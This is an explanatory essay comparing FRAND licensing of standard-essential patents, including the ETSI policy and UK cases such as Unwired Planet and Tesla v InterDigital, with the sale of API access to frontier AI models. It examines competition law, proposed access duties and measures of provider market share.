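# FRAND licensing of standard-essential patents as a template for access to frontier AI models

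## Standard-essential patents, the FRAND promise and the sale of model access

FRAND licensing covers patented technology that an industry cannot avoid using. Companies build phones, cars and electricity meters to shared technical standards, and other companies often own patents on parts of those standards. The owners usually promise to license these patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, which American sources often call RAND. Companies, regulators and courts have argued for decades over what the promise requires. Frontier AI models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available, raise a similar question because many companies now build their products on a model that somebody else owns.

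### A phone and its standard

A standard, such as 4G or 5G, is a shared specification that sets down the protocols products from different makers follow to work together. A phone call usually passes through the products of several rivals. *The History of the ETSI IPR Policy* (Pocknell and Djavaherian, 2023) gives the example of an iPhone with a Qualcomm chipset on AT&T's network that calls a Google Pixel with a MediaTek chipset on Verizon's, over equipment from Nokia and Ericsson. The call goes through because all of these firms follow the same protocols.

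Companies write standards jointly in standards bodies. The best-known one in mobile telephony is the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a French association formed in 1988. It had over 800 members from 66 countries when the UK Supreme Court described it in *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020), a leading judgment on FRAND. ETSI and six counterparts in Asia and the United States develop the mobile standards through a partnership called 3GPP. Members propose their own inventions for the next standard, then compare the proposals and choose among them. They have a lot of money at stake in the choice, because a technology in the standard has an assured market and, as the UK Supreme Court noted, the alternatives left out may disappear altogether.

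Patents cover many of the proposed inventions. A patent is a temporary monopoly on the industrial use of an invention, which a state grants in return for the inventor's disclosure of it. Its owner can ordinarily get an injunction, a court order that forbids others to use the invention in that country. So once a patented technique is part of 5G, ordinary patent law lets its owner block unlicensed makers from selling 5G phones, country by country.

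Such a patent is called a standard-essential patent (SEP), because any product that follows the standard infringes it unless the maker has a licence. Under the intellectual property policy of ETSI (2022), a patent is essential if it is impossible, on "technical (but not commercial) grounds", to make or operate compliant equipment without infringing it. A patent is not essential if there is a workaround, even one that costs too much to use. The patent's owner is the SEP holder, and the company that makes products using the standard is the implementer. Many large phone makers are both.

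One product can need a great many licences. Owners have declared tens of thousands of patents essential to the mobile standards, according to the *Statement of Facts and Issues* in the patent owner Optis's UK Supreme Court dispute with Apple, and ETSI does not check whether the declarations are correct. Cars now need the same licences as phones. *Tesla, Inc and another v InterDigital Patent Holdings, Inc and others* (2026), also before the UK Supreme Court, concerned the patents for Tesla's 5G cars and a platform that licensed about 65 owners' patents as a package.

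### What the promise contains

Standards bodies faced this problem long before mobile phones. According to Pocknell and Djavaherian, the American body now called ANSI decided in 1932 that standards should generally exclude patented designs, unless the owner was willing to grant rights that would "avoid monopolistic tendencies". Competition law pushed in the same direction. When competitors meet, agree to use their own patented technologies and shut out everyone else's, the result can look much like a cartel, and competition authorities warned ETSI of this more than thirty years ago. Pocknell and Djavaherian are licensing lawyers who argue for a demanding reading of FRAND in the present disputes, but ETSI's own text reflects the same worry.

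That text gives two purposes. ETSI wants to reduce the risk that investment in a standard "could be wasted" because an essential patent turns out to be unavailable, and it wants patent owners to be "adequately and fairly rewarded". The first purpose responds to the fear of hold-up, in which a patent owner uses a customer's sunk investment to extract more than the technology was worth before the customer was locked in. For example, a network operator that has put up thousands of 5G masts cannot then choose a different radio technique. The second responds to the fear of hold-out, in which an implementer uses the technology while delaying or refusing a licence on FRAND terms. Because patents are national, an owner that wants to stop a worldwide seller has to sue in one country after another, and a rich implementer may find it cheaper to wait. The UK Supreme Court treated a fair balance between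 patent owners and implementers as a central aim of the arrangement.

When an essential patent comes to ETSI's attention, its Director-General asks the owner to give an irrevocable written undertaking within three months. Under clause 6.1 of the policy, the owner must state that it is "prepared to grant irrevocable licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. The licences must cover at least the manufacture of equipment, its sale or lease, its repair and use, and the use of the standard's methods. The owner may make the undertaking conditional on licensees offering their own patents in return. If it later sells the patent, it must ensure that the buyer takes on the undertaking too.

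An owner can also refuse, and ETSI cannot force it to grant a licence. Before publication, ETSI's General Assembly looks for a viable alternative technology that the patent does not block, and if there is none, work on the standard stops. After publication, a refusal is harder to deal with because companies have already invested. ETSI then asks the owner to reconsider, and its members can vote to rewrite the standard around the patent. The last step is a request to the European Commission, which may consider withdrawing recognition from the standard. Most owners want their technology in the standard, so they promise early, often before anyone knows whether the patent is valid or will prove essential. An implementer can enforce the promise in court, although it was never a party to the exchange between the owner and ETSI.

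Clause 6.1 sets no royalty rate or ceiling and gives no method for calculating a rate. ETSI deliberately leaves these out because it regards specific licensing terms as commercial matters between companies. Other bodies do the same, and according to *Mutually beneficial terms*, part of a report by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, FRAND undertakings typically specify neither a royalty rate nor a process for calculating one.

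The offers that Optis and Apple exchanged show how much room this leaves, since the same FRAND promise covered the patents throughout. Optis asked for $0.86 per device in 2017. Apple offered a single payment of $35 million in April 2018. When Optis went to court in February 2019, it proposed 0.41% of the net selling price. The offers differ in form as well as amount, so comparing them requires assumptions about future sales. At $0.86 per device, for example, $35 million would pay for about 41 million devices.

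### How model providers sell access

A model provider develops a model and sells access to it. Its customers include application developers, companies that build their own products on a model supplied by someone else. One such developer might sell contract-review software to lawyers. The software sends the text of a contract, with instructions, to the provider through an application programming interface (API). The provider runs the model on that text, using computers it owns or rents, and returns the answer through the API. The model itself, a very large file of numbers known as weights, never leaves the provider's control.

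Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages roughly four characters or three quarters of an English word, by the estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Input tokens, which the customer sends, cost less than output tokens, which the model generates. In November 2026 Anthropic, one of the leading providers, charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model for technical work. The previous version had cost a quarter more, according to the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. At Fable 5.2's prices, a task with 50,000 input tokens (about 37,000 words) and 15,000 output tokens (about 11,000 words) costs $0.40 plus $0.60, or one dollar.

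The same provider sells weaker models for much less. In OpenAI's September 2026 price list, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, while the small GPT-6 Luna cost a hundredth as much, at $0.10 and $0.50. Prices also depend on speed. Anthropic charges half price for batches of requests that can wait and double for a fast mode of Fable 5.2.

Providers set rate limits, which cap the requests and tokens that even a paying customer may send per minute. Anthropic sorts customers into usage tiers by their history and standing, according to its *Rate limits* page as of December 2026. On the Start tier, a customer may send Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 input tokens and receive up to 100,000 output tokens a minute, and may spend at most $500 a month. A customer running at both token limits, at list prices and without any stored text, would spend $8 a minute and reach the monthly cap in just over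 an hour. The Scale tier allows eight times as many tokens per minute and up to $200,000 of spending a month. Anthropic describes these figures as maximums and does not guarantee any minimum.

The customer buys access to a particular version of a model. Each version has its own name, price and limits, and providers release new versions every few months and eventually withdraw old ones. Versions also differ in how recent their training data is. GPT-6 Astra's runs to 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some names can move from one version to another. OpenAI sells models for cybersecurity work under names ending in "latest", and when it switches such a name to a newer model, the price changes to match.

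Published prices are also only a starting point for large customers. Anthropic negotiates volume discounts case by case and offers enterprise customers their own rate limits, support and contract terms. OpenAI has enterprise agreements with discounts too. Outsiders seldom see what a particular large customer pays.

Every customer also accepts the provider's terms of service, which include a usage policy, the contractual rules on what customers may do with the model and its outputs. The provider can enforce some of these rules within the service because every request passes through its systems. For instance, many requests to Fable 5.2 about cybersecurity or biology go to a less capable model if Anthropic's safeguards flag them, though security teams and life scientists can apply for wider access. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. OpenAI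 restricts one of its life-sciences models to approved internal research. A level of access that a provider offers to only some customers is a capability tier, unlike the usage tiers above, which concern volume.

Application developers can buy model access from the large cloud companies, which resell models alongside storage and computing, instead of directly from the provider. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's partner-operated service, the cloud company sends the invoice and sets its own regional prices. The provider keeps more control on Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic calculates the charge at its own rates, applies any negotiated discount and reports the total every hour to Amazon's marketplace, which bills the customer. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, Anthropic also manages the rate limits there directly, so it decides how much a customer may use.

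Providers also sell their own applications. Anthropic includes Fable 5.2 in its subscriptions for individuals and organisations and in Claude Code, its coding tool. OpenAI offers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. A start-up that sells a coding assistant built on either company's model is therefore buying from a competitor.

The main alternative to buying model access is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights and run the model, subject to its licence. These users do not need the developer's servers, pay no per-token charge to run their own copy, and can keep the same version for as long as they like. However, they must provide the computers and the staff to maintain them.

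### A permission and a service

Whether a FRAND concept could govern the prices, capability tiers or usage policies of frontier models, and what somebody would have to add if it could not, depends on the details of that concept. But one difference between licensing patents and selling model access is relevant to every concept.

A patent licence gives an implementer permission to do what it can already do. ETSI makes its standards publicly available, and a competent manufacturer can build a working 5G phone from them without help from the SEP holders, but it lacks the legal right to do so without a licence. The High Court judge in the Optis case found that SEP holders generally approach the companies they want as licensees, rather than the reverse. Optis first approached Apple in late 2016 or early 2017, and about two years of talks produced no licence. Apple's phones worked without one, but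 English courts later held that Apple had infringed several of the patents.

Model access is a continuing service, since the provider's servers must compute every answer. An application developer without access cannot start using the model and pay later, because the weights are on servers it does not control. An SEP holder has nothing further to make or deliver when an implementer sells ten thousand more phones, whereas a model provider must supply the processors and electricity to handle ten thousand more requests from a developer.

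## Where the duty to license comes from

Patent law ordinarily lets an owner refuse anyone a licence, so a duty to license has to come from elsewhere. For the mobile standards, it comes mainly from a contract the owner signs voluntarily. Competition law adds a second basis, and in some industries legislators impose a similar duty outright.

### What the patent owner gives and gets

An SEP holder that signs ETSI's undertaking gives up the power to shut out a company willing to pay FRAND royalties. In *Unwired Planet*, the UK Supreme Court described the undertaking as a "contractual derogation" from the owner's ordinary right to an injunction. Unless the owner excludes some patents in writing, the undertaking also covers every current and future essential patent in the same family, meaning patents on the same invention in other countries.

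In return, the holder gets its technology into the standard and can collect royalties from the whole industry. Suppose two companies propose rival ways of correcting errors in a radio signal, and either would work. A company that refuses to promise may lose to its rival and earn nothing, so giving up the chance to pick its licensees or charge more than a FRAND rate is a small sacrifice by comparison. ETSI can ask for the promise at this point because it can still choose the rival technique.

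### How strangers can enforce the promise

Implementers can enforce the promise because French law governs the ETSI policy and recognises the *stipulation pour autrui*. In this kind of contract, one party promises another to do something for a third party, here the implementer. Article 1206 of the French Civil Code gives the third party a direct right to what was promised, as Matthieu Dhenne explains in *A Mode of Performance, Not a Discharge* (Wolters Kluwer).

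Lawyers disagree about what the implementer has a right to. Clause 6.1 fixes no royalty, territory or duration, so Dhenne argues that a company cannot accept it as a finished offer simply by making phones. But French law allows a court to work out missing terms from the contract, trade practice and the parties' earlier dealings. Dhenne concludes that the court can identify FRAND terms and require the holder to offer them, but that the promise alone does not let the court create the licence for the parties. According to Dhenne, the French judge Nathalie Sabotier went further at a Paris conference in November 2025, saying that an implementer can have a court compel the holder to conclude the licence itself.

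English courts have largely avoided the problem by attaching conditions to the injunction. Unwired Planet, a licensing company, bought a portfolio from Ericsson in 2013 and sued Huawei, whose own licence from Ericsson had run out in 2012. The portfolio contained 276 patents and applications declared essential in 42 countries, only 29 of them British. After the High Court found two of the British patents valid and essential, Mr Justice Birss held that a willing owner and a willing licensee would agree on a single worldwide licence and would regard negotiating country by country as "madness". He set the royalties and granted an injunction that would lapse if Huawei took the worldwide licence.

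Huawei objected that Britain accounted for only 1% of its sales of the relevant products, and that the portfolio's value depended on Chinese patents, which only Chinese courts could judge. The UK Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the worldwide licence in 2020. English courts are still setting royalties for such licences. On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court sent the dispute between Optis and Apple back for a new calculation, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *The U.K. Supreme Court’s Decision in Optis v. Apple* (2026).

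An SEP holder that will not offer the court's terms cannot get an injunction to keep the implementer out of the British market, and an implementer that will not accept them may have to leave it. A model provider's promise of access could take the same contractual form, since common-law countries also recognise contracts for the benefit of third parties, but the remedy would have to differ. A court can protect a phone maker by refusing an injunction, which lets it keep selling phones. An application developer without access would need the court to order the provider to serve it, or to award damages.

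### Competition law as a second basis

*A FRAND Regime for Dominant Digital Platforms*, by Heim and Nikolic, describes two ways European competition law supports FRAND licensing. Article 101 of the EU treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission treats a standards body as safe from this rule, in principle, if it has a FRAND policy. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position. In *Huawei v ZTE* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant SEP holder that has promised FRAND terms can abuse its position by seeking an injunction without first taking certain steps, including making a FRAND offer.

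The treaty rules in these examples build on an existing promise. The German Federal Court of Justice went further in a case about a *de facto* standard, a technology that the market adopts without a standards body. According to Heim and Nikolic, the court allowed an infringer to raise a competition-law defence because the infringer could not get a FRAND-like licence, even though the patent owner had never promised one.

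This German case is the closest patent precedent for a frontier model, because a model also becomes important through use. But it gave a defence to a company that already had the technology, and competition law of this kind applies only to a dominant owner. Dhenne would give competition law a smaller role. Comparative Patent Remedies' *Dhenne on A Contractual Theory of FRAND* (2026) summarises the book as treating the undertaking as a legal counterweight to technical indispensability, with competition law and patent law both subordinate to it. In the Wolters Kluwer article, Dhenne insists that an owner is not obliged to provide a technology merely because it is indispensable. That position works well for ETSI standards, where there is nearly always a promise to interpret. No model provider has made an equivalent promise, so on Dhenne's view a developer would have no claim until somebody created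 one.

### A price set by someone who promised nothing

SEP holders often license through an intermediary. In *Tesla v InterDigital*, Tesla wanted to launch 5G cars in Britain. An intermediary called Avanci offered carmakers a licence to about 170,000 patents for $32 per vehicle, on behalf of owners that included InterDigital and numbered 89 by the time of the Supreme Court hearing. Each owner had given ETSI a FRAND undertaking, but Avanci had given none. It owned no patents and could license only the whole package.

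Tesla considered the $32 fee too high. In December 2023 it asked the English courts to declare that it was entitled to a FRAND licence to the package and that the current fee was not FRAND, and to determine what fee would be. The High Court threw out these claims in 2024, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision by a majority in March 2025.

The majority reasoned that each owner had promised to license only its own patents. Under their agreement with Avanci, the owners did not set the package price, and they remained free to license separately. *Tesla v Interdigital*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, reports that Tesla had already taken a separate licence from one of them. Lord Justice Phillips added that Tesla was asking for a bulk discount, which no owner had promised. Lord Justice Arnold dissented because it would be impractical for Tesla to negotiate with every owner.

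On 27 July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously allowed Tesla's claims to go ahead. It found nothing in the wording of the FRAND obligation to suggest an owner's duty ends when it licenses jointly through an agent. According to Solicitors Journal's *Tesla v InterDigital*, the majority in the court below had answered a case Tesla was not making. Tesla argued that InterDigital could not escape its existing promise by choosing to join a package. It did not argue that owners had to join one. The Supreme Court thought the policy against hold-up applied to joint offers "with as much if not more force" (quoted in Freshfields' *A big splash in a patent pool!*, 2026), since the owners together controlled most of the patents a carmaker needed.

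The court also accepted that the package, at a FRAND price, might be the only FRAND licence realistically available. Avanci's own arguments helped Tesla here. Its counsel told the court that without the package, 89 owners and 86 car brands would need more than 7,500 separate licences, and called this a "licensing debacle". If separate licences are so impractical, the owners' individual promises are of little use to a carmaker unless a court can examine the package price.

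The Supreme Court was ruling on whether the claims had a real prospect of success. The High Court still has to decide whether the package must be FRAND and whether $32 is too high. The Supreme Court also rejected Tesla's broadest argument, that every offer to license an SEP must be FRAND. An owner may offer other terms as long as FRAND terms are also genuinely available.

Several objections remain after the ruling. Before the judgment, Mallinson, a telecoms consultant who testifies as an expert witness, argued in *FRAND commitments include no right to a platform licence* (2026) that package licensing depends on standard terms that stay fixed after launch, and that patent owners may be less willing to join if any dissatisfied customer can have a court revise the price. Avanci called its programme optional and stressed that every participating carmaker pays on the same published terms, in a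 statement carried in *Tesla wins UK Supreme Court appeal against InterDigital & Avanci* (2026) by ip fray, a blog fiercely critical of the ruling. Dhenne, who supports the decision, thinks the hardest problem at trial will be fairness to the dozens of owners who are not in court but whose income depends on the result.

Mallinson says that carmakers keep their protection because every owner must still offer a separate FRAND licence. That makes the programme optional only if a carmaker can obtain enough of these licences to sell its cars, which is doubtful if Avanci's counsel was right about the debacle. Tesla's separate licence from one owner shows that such a deal is possible, but not that a carmaker could make 89 of them.

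### A model resold through a cloud platform

The same question would arise if a model provider made a FRAND promise and a cloud company resold the model. Suppose Anthropic had promised FRAND terms to every application developer, and a developer bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets regional prices but had made no such promise. By the reasoning in *Tesla*, Anthropic's promise would not lapse just because the sale went through Amazon.

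The developer would still have a weaker case than Tesla. Avanci acts as the patent owners' agent, whereas a cloud company that sets its own prices looks more like an independent reseller. The developer can also usually buy directly from the provider, by opening one account instead of negotiating 89 licences. If Anthropic's direct price were FRAND, a higher price on Bedrock would not break its promise, because FRAND terms would be available directly. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic calculates the charge itself, so its promise would apply without the *Tesla* argument.

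The case would be stronger if the cloud were the only practical route, for instance for a bank whose rules keep its data with one cloud company. In a related example from *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, Microsoft's Azure was the only big cloud that offered OpenAI's GPT-5 natively at the time. A promise for models could cover resale by requiring the provider to pass the duty on to its resellers. ETSI similarly requires the seller of a patent to bind the buyer to the same duty.

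### FRAND duties that legislators impose

A company under an imposed FRAND duty never agreed to it and receives nothing in exchange. The EU has used such duties widely. *Applying FRAND in the Digital Economy*, the consultancy Ecorys' summary of its 2025 study, counts around thirty EU acts with FRAND or similar provisions. They include the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act, which covers access to large platforms and to some of their data, such as search data.

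Heim and Nikolic surveyed many of the older acts in 2019. These acts tend to specify the company that must give access, what it must share and some principle for the price, which clause 6.1 of the ETSI policy does not provide. The table gives examples of the rules as they stood in 2019.

| Who must give access | To what | Guidance on price |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that have registered a chemical | Safety studies that later registrants need | A proportionate share of the cost of the necessary information |
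| Public bodies | Documents for re-use | Normally the marginal cost of copying and supplying them |
| Carmakers | Repair and maintenance information | A reasonable and proportionate fee that takes account of how much the repairer uses |
| Participants in EU-funded research | Results that other participants need to exploit their own | Appropriate conditions, possibly free of royalties |

Heim and Nikolic proposed extending this approach to dominant digital platforms. A platform could adopt FRAND access in advance, as a safe harbour from competition claims, or a legislator could require it. They favoured FRAND partly because the parties first try to negotiate a price themselves, which spares the authority from setting one. They also thought competition cases were a poor substitute for general rules, because investigations take years and each decision depends on the facts of the case.

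Their survey shows that a legislator can impose FRAND terms without a standards body. It is weaker evidence that the terms would suit model access, because most of the duties in the table concern information, which costs little to supply to one more user, unlike model access. Telecoms regulation is a closer match. Operators must connect rivals to working networks, and national regulators can require operators with significant market power to be transparent and treat rivals equally, and can even control their prices directly. This demands more than a promise to negotiate, and it requires a permanent regulator.

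### What a model provider would receive

Each application developer chooses which model to use, and no standards body selects one for the whole industry. Providers win developers' business on quality and price, without promising anything about future access. No one has ETSI's power to tell an owner, before the industry commits itself, that its technology will be left out unless it signs a licensing commitment. The EU's standards bodies are writing AI standards, and CMS's *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that these could produce SEPs. A FRAND promise on those patents would not give anyone access to a model.

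AI companies have volunteered to share patents when each gained something from the others. In April 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Genentech announced the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL). Its nine members license one another's patents for use in foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, and in the software that supports them. The licence is worldwide and royalty-free, and membership costs $25,000 a year, or less for smaller companies. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that the members hold more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined.

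SAIL grants no access to models. A start-up that joined could use a patented training method in its own model without risking a lawsuit from another member, but it would still pay Anthropic's usual prices for Claude, or get no access if Anthropic declined to sell. The licence also excludes user applications and interfaces, which most application developers make. Members have a clear reason to join, since each could otherwise sue the others. IBM holds about 60% of the patents that qualify and Anthropic only 0.3%, so Anthropic gains rights to far more patents than it contributes. An application developer has no comparable threat to give up in exchange for a promise of model access.

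Ramzanali and Rajan want to protect developers by putting model providers under a duty of neutrality. Their main example is Windsurf, a coding start-up. In mid-2025, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, Anthropic told the start-up that it would lose direct access to certain Claude models within five days. Ramzanali and Rajan identify four ways to establish the duty: an act of Congress, a rule by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a remedy in an antitrust case and a voluntary pledge.

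They prefer a statute because it would cover the whole sector at once and would not depend on a provider's consent. Their draft would ban unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers, and they say it would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. However, the draft is mainly about equal treatment, which is only part of FRAND. A provider could comply by charging everyone the same very high price. Congress would have to add a rule on price levels to cover the "fair and reasonable" part as well.

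The FTC could issue a rule without new legislation, using its existing power over unfair methods of competition. Ramzanali and Rajan expect a court challenge because the rule would be the first of its kind in the modern era. They suggest that Congress define discrimination in API access as unfair competition, and the rule's legal basis would remain uncertain until it did.

An antitrust remedy comes only after somebody wins a case, and it covers only the losing company, a process Ramzanali and Rajan compare to whack-a-mole. Such a case may also be hard to win, because American courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half of a market. By one estimate for 2025 that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, Anthropic had 40% of spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. They reply that the lead may pass from one provider to the next, with each holding a monopoly for some months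 after a major release. If so, antitrust is an especially bad fit, because a lawsuit would usually last longer than the monopoly.

Ramzanali and Rajan think the voluntary pledge is unlikely to work, because providers have no incentive to accept limits without pressure and outsiders would struggle to detect violations. They may be too pessimistic about the incentive, since a smaller provider could win customers by promising not to cut them off, particularly after what happened to Windsurf. But the pledge would have to be a contract that developers could enforce, like the ETSI undertaking, because a provider can withdraw a statement of principles at any time. The largest providers, whose promises would matter most, would have the least need to attract customers this way.

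### What governments could offer in return

Governments could supply the missing incentive. The following ideas apply existing practice to AI models, and neither Ramzanali and Rajan nor Heim and Nikolic propose them.

A government that buys a lot of model access could make a FRAND undertaking a condition of its contracts. It would then be in roughly the same position as ETSI, with something valuable to offer before the provider has committed itself, and application developers could enforce the promise as third parties. The provider could still decline, as a patent owner can, and probably would if the contract were worth less to it than the freedom to choose its customers and prices. A condition set by one agency would therefore achieve less than a common condition across the whole government.

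A government could attach a similar condition to subsidised computing power, requiring a company that trains a model on public computers to give others access to the model on fair and reasonable terms. Heim and Nikolic write that the EU's Horizon 2020 research programme required participants to give one another access to results on such terms, and Ecorys reports that state-aid decisions increasingly rely on FRAND requirements too. The condition would work best on smaller developers that need the subsidy, because the leading providers have raised billions from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia and could do without it.

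Merger control offers a stronger inducement, since a company may need an authority's approval to complete a deal. When the payment companies Worldline and Equens merged, they agreed to license essential payment software to rivals on FRAND terms. According to Heim and Nikolic, they also capped software maintenance fees for ten years, gave a trustee access to their contracts and prices, and promised to serve rivals ahead of Worldline's own subsidiary in a shortage. If they seriously broke these commitments, rivals would get the source code for free. A similar promise about shortages would help application developers, who compete with a provider's own products for the same processors.

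Regulators can impose merger conditions only when there is a merger to review. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Instead, Google paid $2.4 billion in a deal that brought it Windsurf's chief executive and other key staff. Ramzanali and Rajan describe this type of deal as designed to evade scrutiny of acquisitions.

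## When a patent or a model is essential

An SEP holder owes FRAND terms only on patents that are essential, which engineers can check. No frontier model is essential in the same technical sense, so a FRAND duty for models would need a different trigger. The obvious candidate is economic dependence, where a developer could in principle avoid the model but could not stay in business without it.

### How experts check a patent

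A patent ends with numbered claims, each of which lists the features of the protected invention. A product normally infringes a claim only if it has all of those features. A patent is essential if the standard requires every feature of at least one claim, so that no compliant product can avoid that claim.

Suppose a patent claim covers a phone that divides a message into blocks, adds a check value to each block, and asks the sender to repeat any block that fails the check. If the standard requires the first two steps but lets manufacturers choose how to handle failed blocks, a compliant phone can avoid the claim. The patent is therefore not essential, even if every other way of handling failed blocks is slow and expensive.

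Engineers set out this comparison in a claim chart, which places each feature of the claim beside the passage of the standard that requires it. In court, expert witnesses dispute what the claim means and whether the passage is compulsory. The judge must also decide whether the patent is valid, since a claim can match the standard and still be invalid because the invention was obvious. A trial over one or two patents can take a week, so courts cannot examine a large portfolio this way. Experts check whole portfolios more quickly, often by examining a sample, and joint licensing programmes usually pay independent evaluators to check patents before admitting them.

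ETSI leaves the initial judgement to patent owners, who have good reasons to declare too many patents. They declare patents while engineers are still writing the standard and patent offices are still examining the claims, so either may change later. An owner that hides an essential patent risks losing the right to enforce it, whereas an unnecessary declaration costs almost nothing and makes the portfolio look bigger in licensing talks. In 2005 David Goodman and Robert Myers published a review of 732 patent families declared essential to 3G standards. They judged only 21% of them to be essential.

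Patent owners have an incentive to declare their patents essential, because they can then ask a whole industry for royalties. A model provider would have an incentive not to declare its model essential, since it already charges its customers and the declaration would only add a duty to serve them. So somebody other than the provider would have to decide which models are essential.

No model would ever count as essential under the test used for patents. A contract-review product, for example, does not have to follow a specification that only one model can satisfy. Its developer can send the same contract to a different model. If the answers are worse or cost more, that is a commercial problem under ETSI's definition, and it does not make the first model essential.

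### Indispensability in EU competition law

A dominant company in the EU may ordinarily refuse to supply a competitor. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), Zapata Sevilla sets out the exception that the Court of Justice developed in *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS*. A refusal is an abuse if the input is indispensable for competing, the refusal is likely to eliminate competition in the downstream market, and the company has no objective justification. Where intellectual property protects the input, the refusal must also keep a new product off the market.

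*Bronner* shows how strict this test is. A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The court ruled in 1998 that the network was not indispensable, because newspapers could also reach readers by post or through shops, even if less conveniently. The newspaper also had to show that a second network would be uneconomic for a publisher as large as its rival, not just for a small one. Unlike ETSI's definition, this test takes cost into account, but an application developer would still fail it today, because other providers sell comparable models and several companies have found it worthwhile to build one.

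Zapata Sevilla wants to keep the standard strict. He argues that companies invest in better models partly because they can use them to enter new markets, and that compulsory access would reduce the reward. He also disputes that large technology companies can always recover their investments, citing failures such as Windows Phone and Google Plus. But he accepts that requiring indispensability may be too strict for digital markets, where no law or physical limit stops a rival from creating an alternative. He would relax that requirement considerably and make the justification test strict instead. A refusal would then be an abuse only if its only plausible purpose is to exclude competitors. One sign of that purpose would be a provider giving up short-term profit to harm a rival later.

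This version tests the provider's motive rather than whether the model is essential. A provider would also seldom fail it, because one that cuts off a competitor can nearly always cite the shortage of processors or the risk of misuse as its reason.

EU courts have moved away from requiring indispensability. Zapata Sevilla notes that under *Slovak Telekom*, a product need not be indispensable if a dominant company agrees to supply it but on terms that harm competition. A developer with slow, unreliable access might therefore have an easier case than one with no access at all. In February 2025, after his article appeared, the Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to make a car-charging app work with Android Auto. It held that a platform need not be indispensable if the dominant company built it for others to use as well as itself. A model sold through an API appears to fit that description.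 If so, the main obstacle for a European developer is proving that the provider is dominant.

### Cognitive infrastructure

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, reject strict indispensability and propose a test designed for AI. They call a model service "cognitive infrastructure" if it meets three conditions:

- Other companies' products rely on it, and switching would require substantial re-engineering and re-testing or would measurably worsen cost, quality or legal compliance.
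- The company that controls it also sells products that compete with its API customers.
- That company can damage rivals without changing its prices, for example by slowing their service or withholding features and new versions.

Anthropic and OpenAI clearly meet the second condition, since both sell coding tools, and they meet the third because they control rate limits and access to each version. Whether they count as infrastructure therefore depends on the first condition, reliance, which is loosely defined. Replacing a database or a payment system usually takes substantial re-engineering too, and few people would call every such supplier infrastructure. Besanson and Celani set a numerical threshold for unequal service quality but none for reliance.

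Their criteria for when duties should apply are tighter. They look for switching costs across a meaningful set of products, and for a sustained gap between the model and its close substitutes on measures that customers pay for. An outsider can measure such a gap.

### The natural monopoly argument

A third approach looks at the economics of the industry rather than the position of its customers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply it more cheaply than several. Training is a large fixed cost, and they thought that running the model was cheap by comparison, so the average cost falls as output grows. To recover training costs of $100 million, roughly the estimate they cite for GPT-4, a company needs $100 from each of one million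 customers but only $10 from each of ten million. Shortages of data, computing power and skilled staff make entry harder still. They expected intense competition among weaker models, and suggested that regulators might have to treat the leading providers like public utilities, with rules on prices and equal access.

OpenAI was the clear leader when Vipra and Korinek wrote, but it did not become a monopoly. One reason is that providers replace their models every few months and must pay the fixed cost again each time, so a challenger can compete for each new generation. Vipra and Korinek anticipated part of this, noting that a leader would need to keep investing to stay ahead. They also said the market might settle on a small number of producers, which has proved a much better prediction than monopoly.

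### Market shares

The best-known figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The 2025 shares that Ramzanali and Rajan cite are from *2025*, the firm's annual report on business AI. To estimate them, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American decision-makers on how they divided their work between models, weighted the answers by company size and compared the results with public financial data. In the next edition, *2026* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), the shares were 55%, 31% and 9%, and the three companies' combined share had risen from 88% to 95%.

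The order differs on other measures. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts how many business customers of the payments company Ramp pay each provider. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a small survey about the platforms companies use to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

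| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2025 (Tully and colleagues) | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Businesses paying the provider, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Main platform for building agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

A survey by another venture firm, a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56% when Menlo already ranked Anthropic first. An authority that relied on one survey could easily regulate the wrong company.

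Even an accurate share would not measure how much businesses depend on a supplier. In Kharazian's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for AI, 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI. At least 28.6% must therefore pay both, which is about half of the businesses that pay for AI. These businesses already have a second supplier, although some may use it only for an office chatbot and would still need months to move a product to it.

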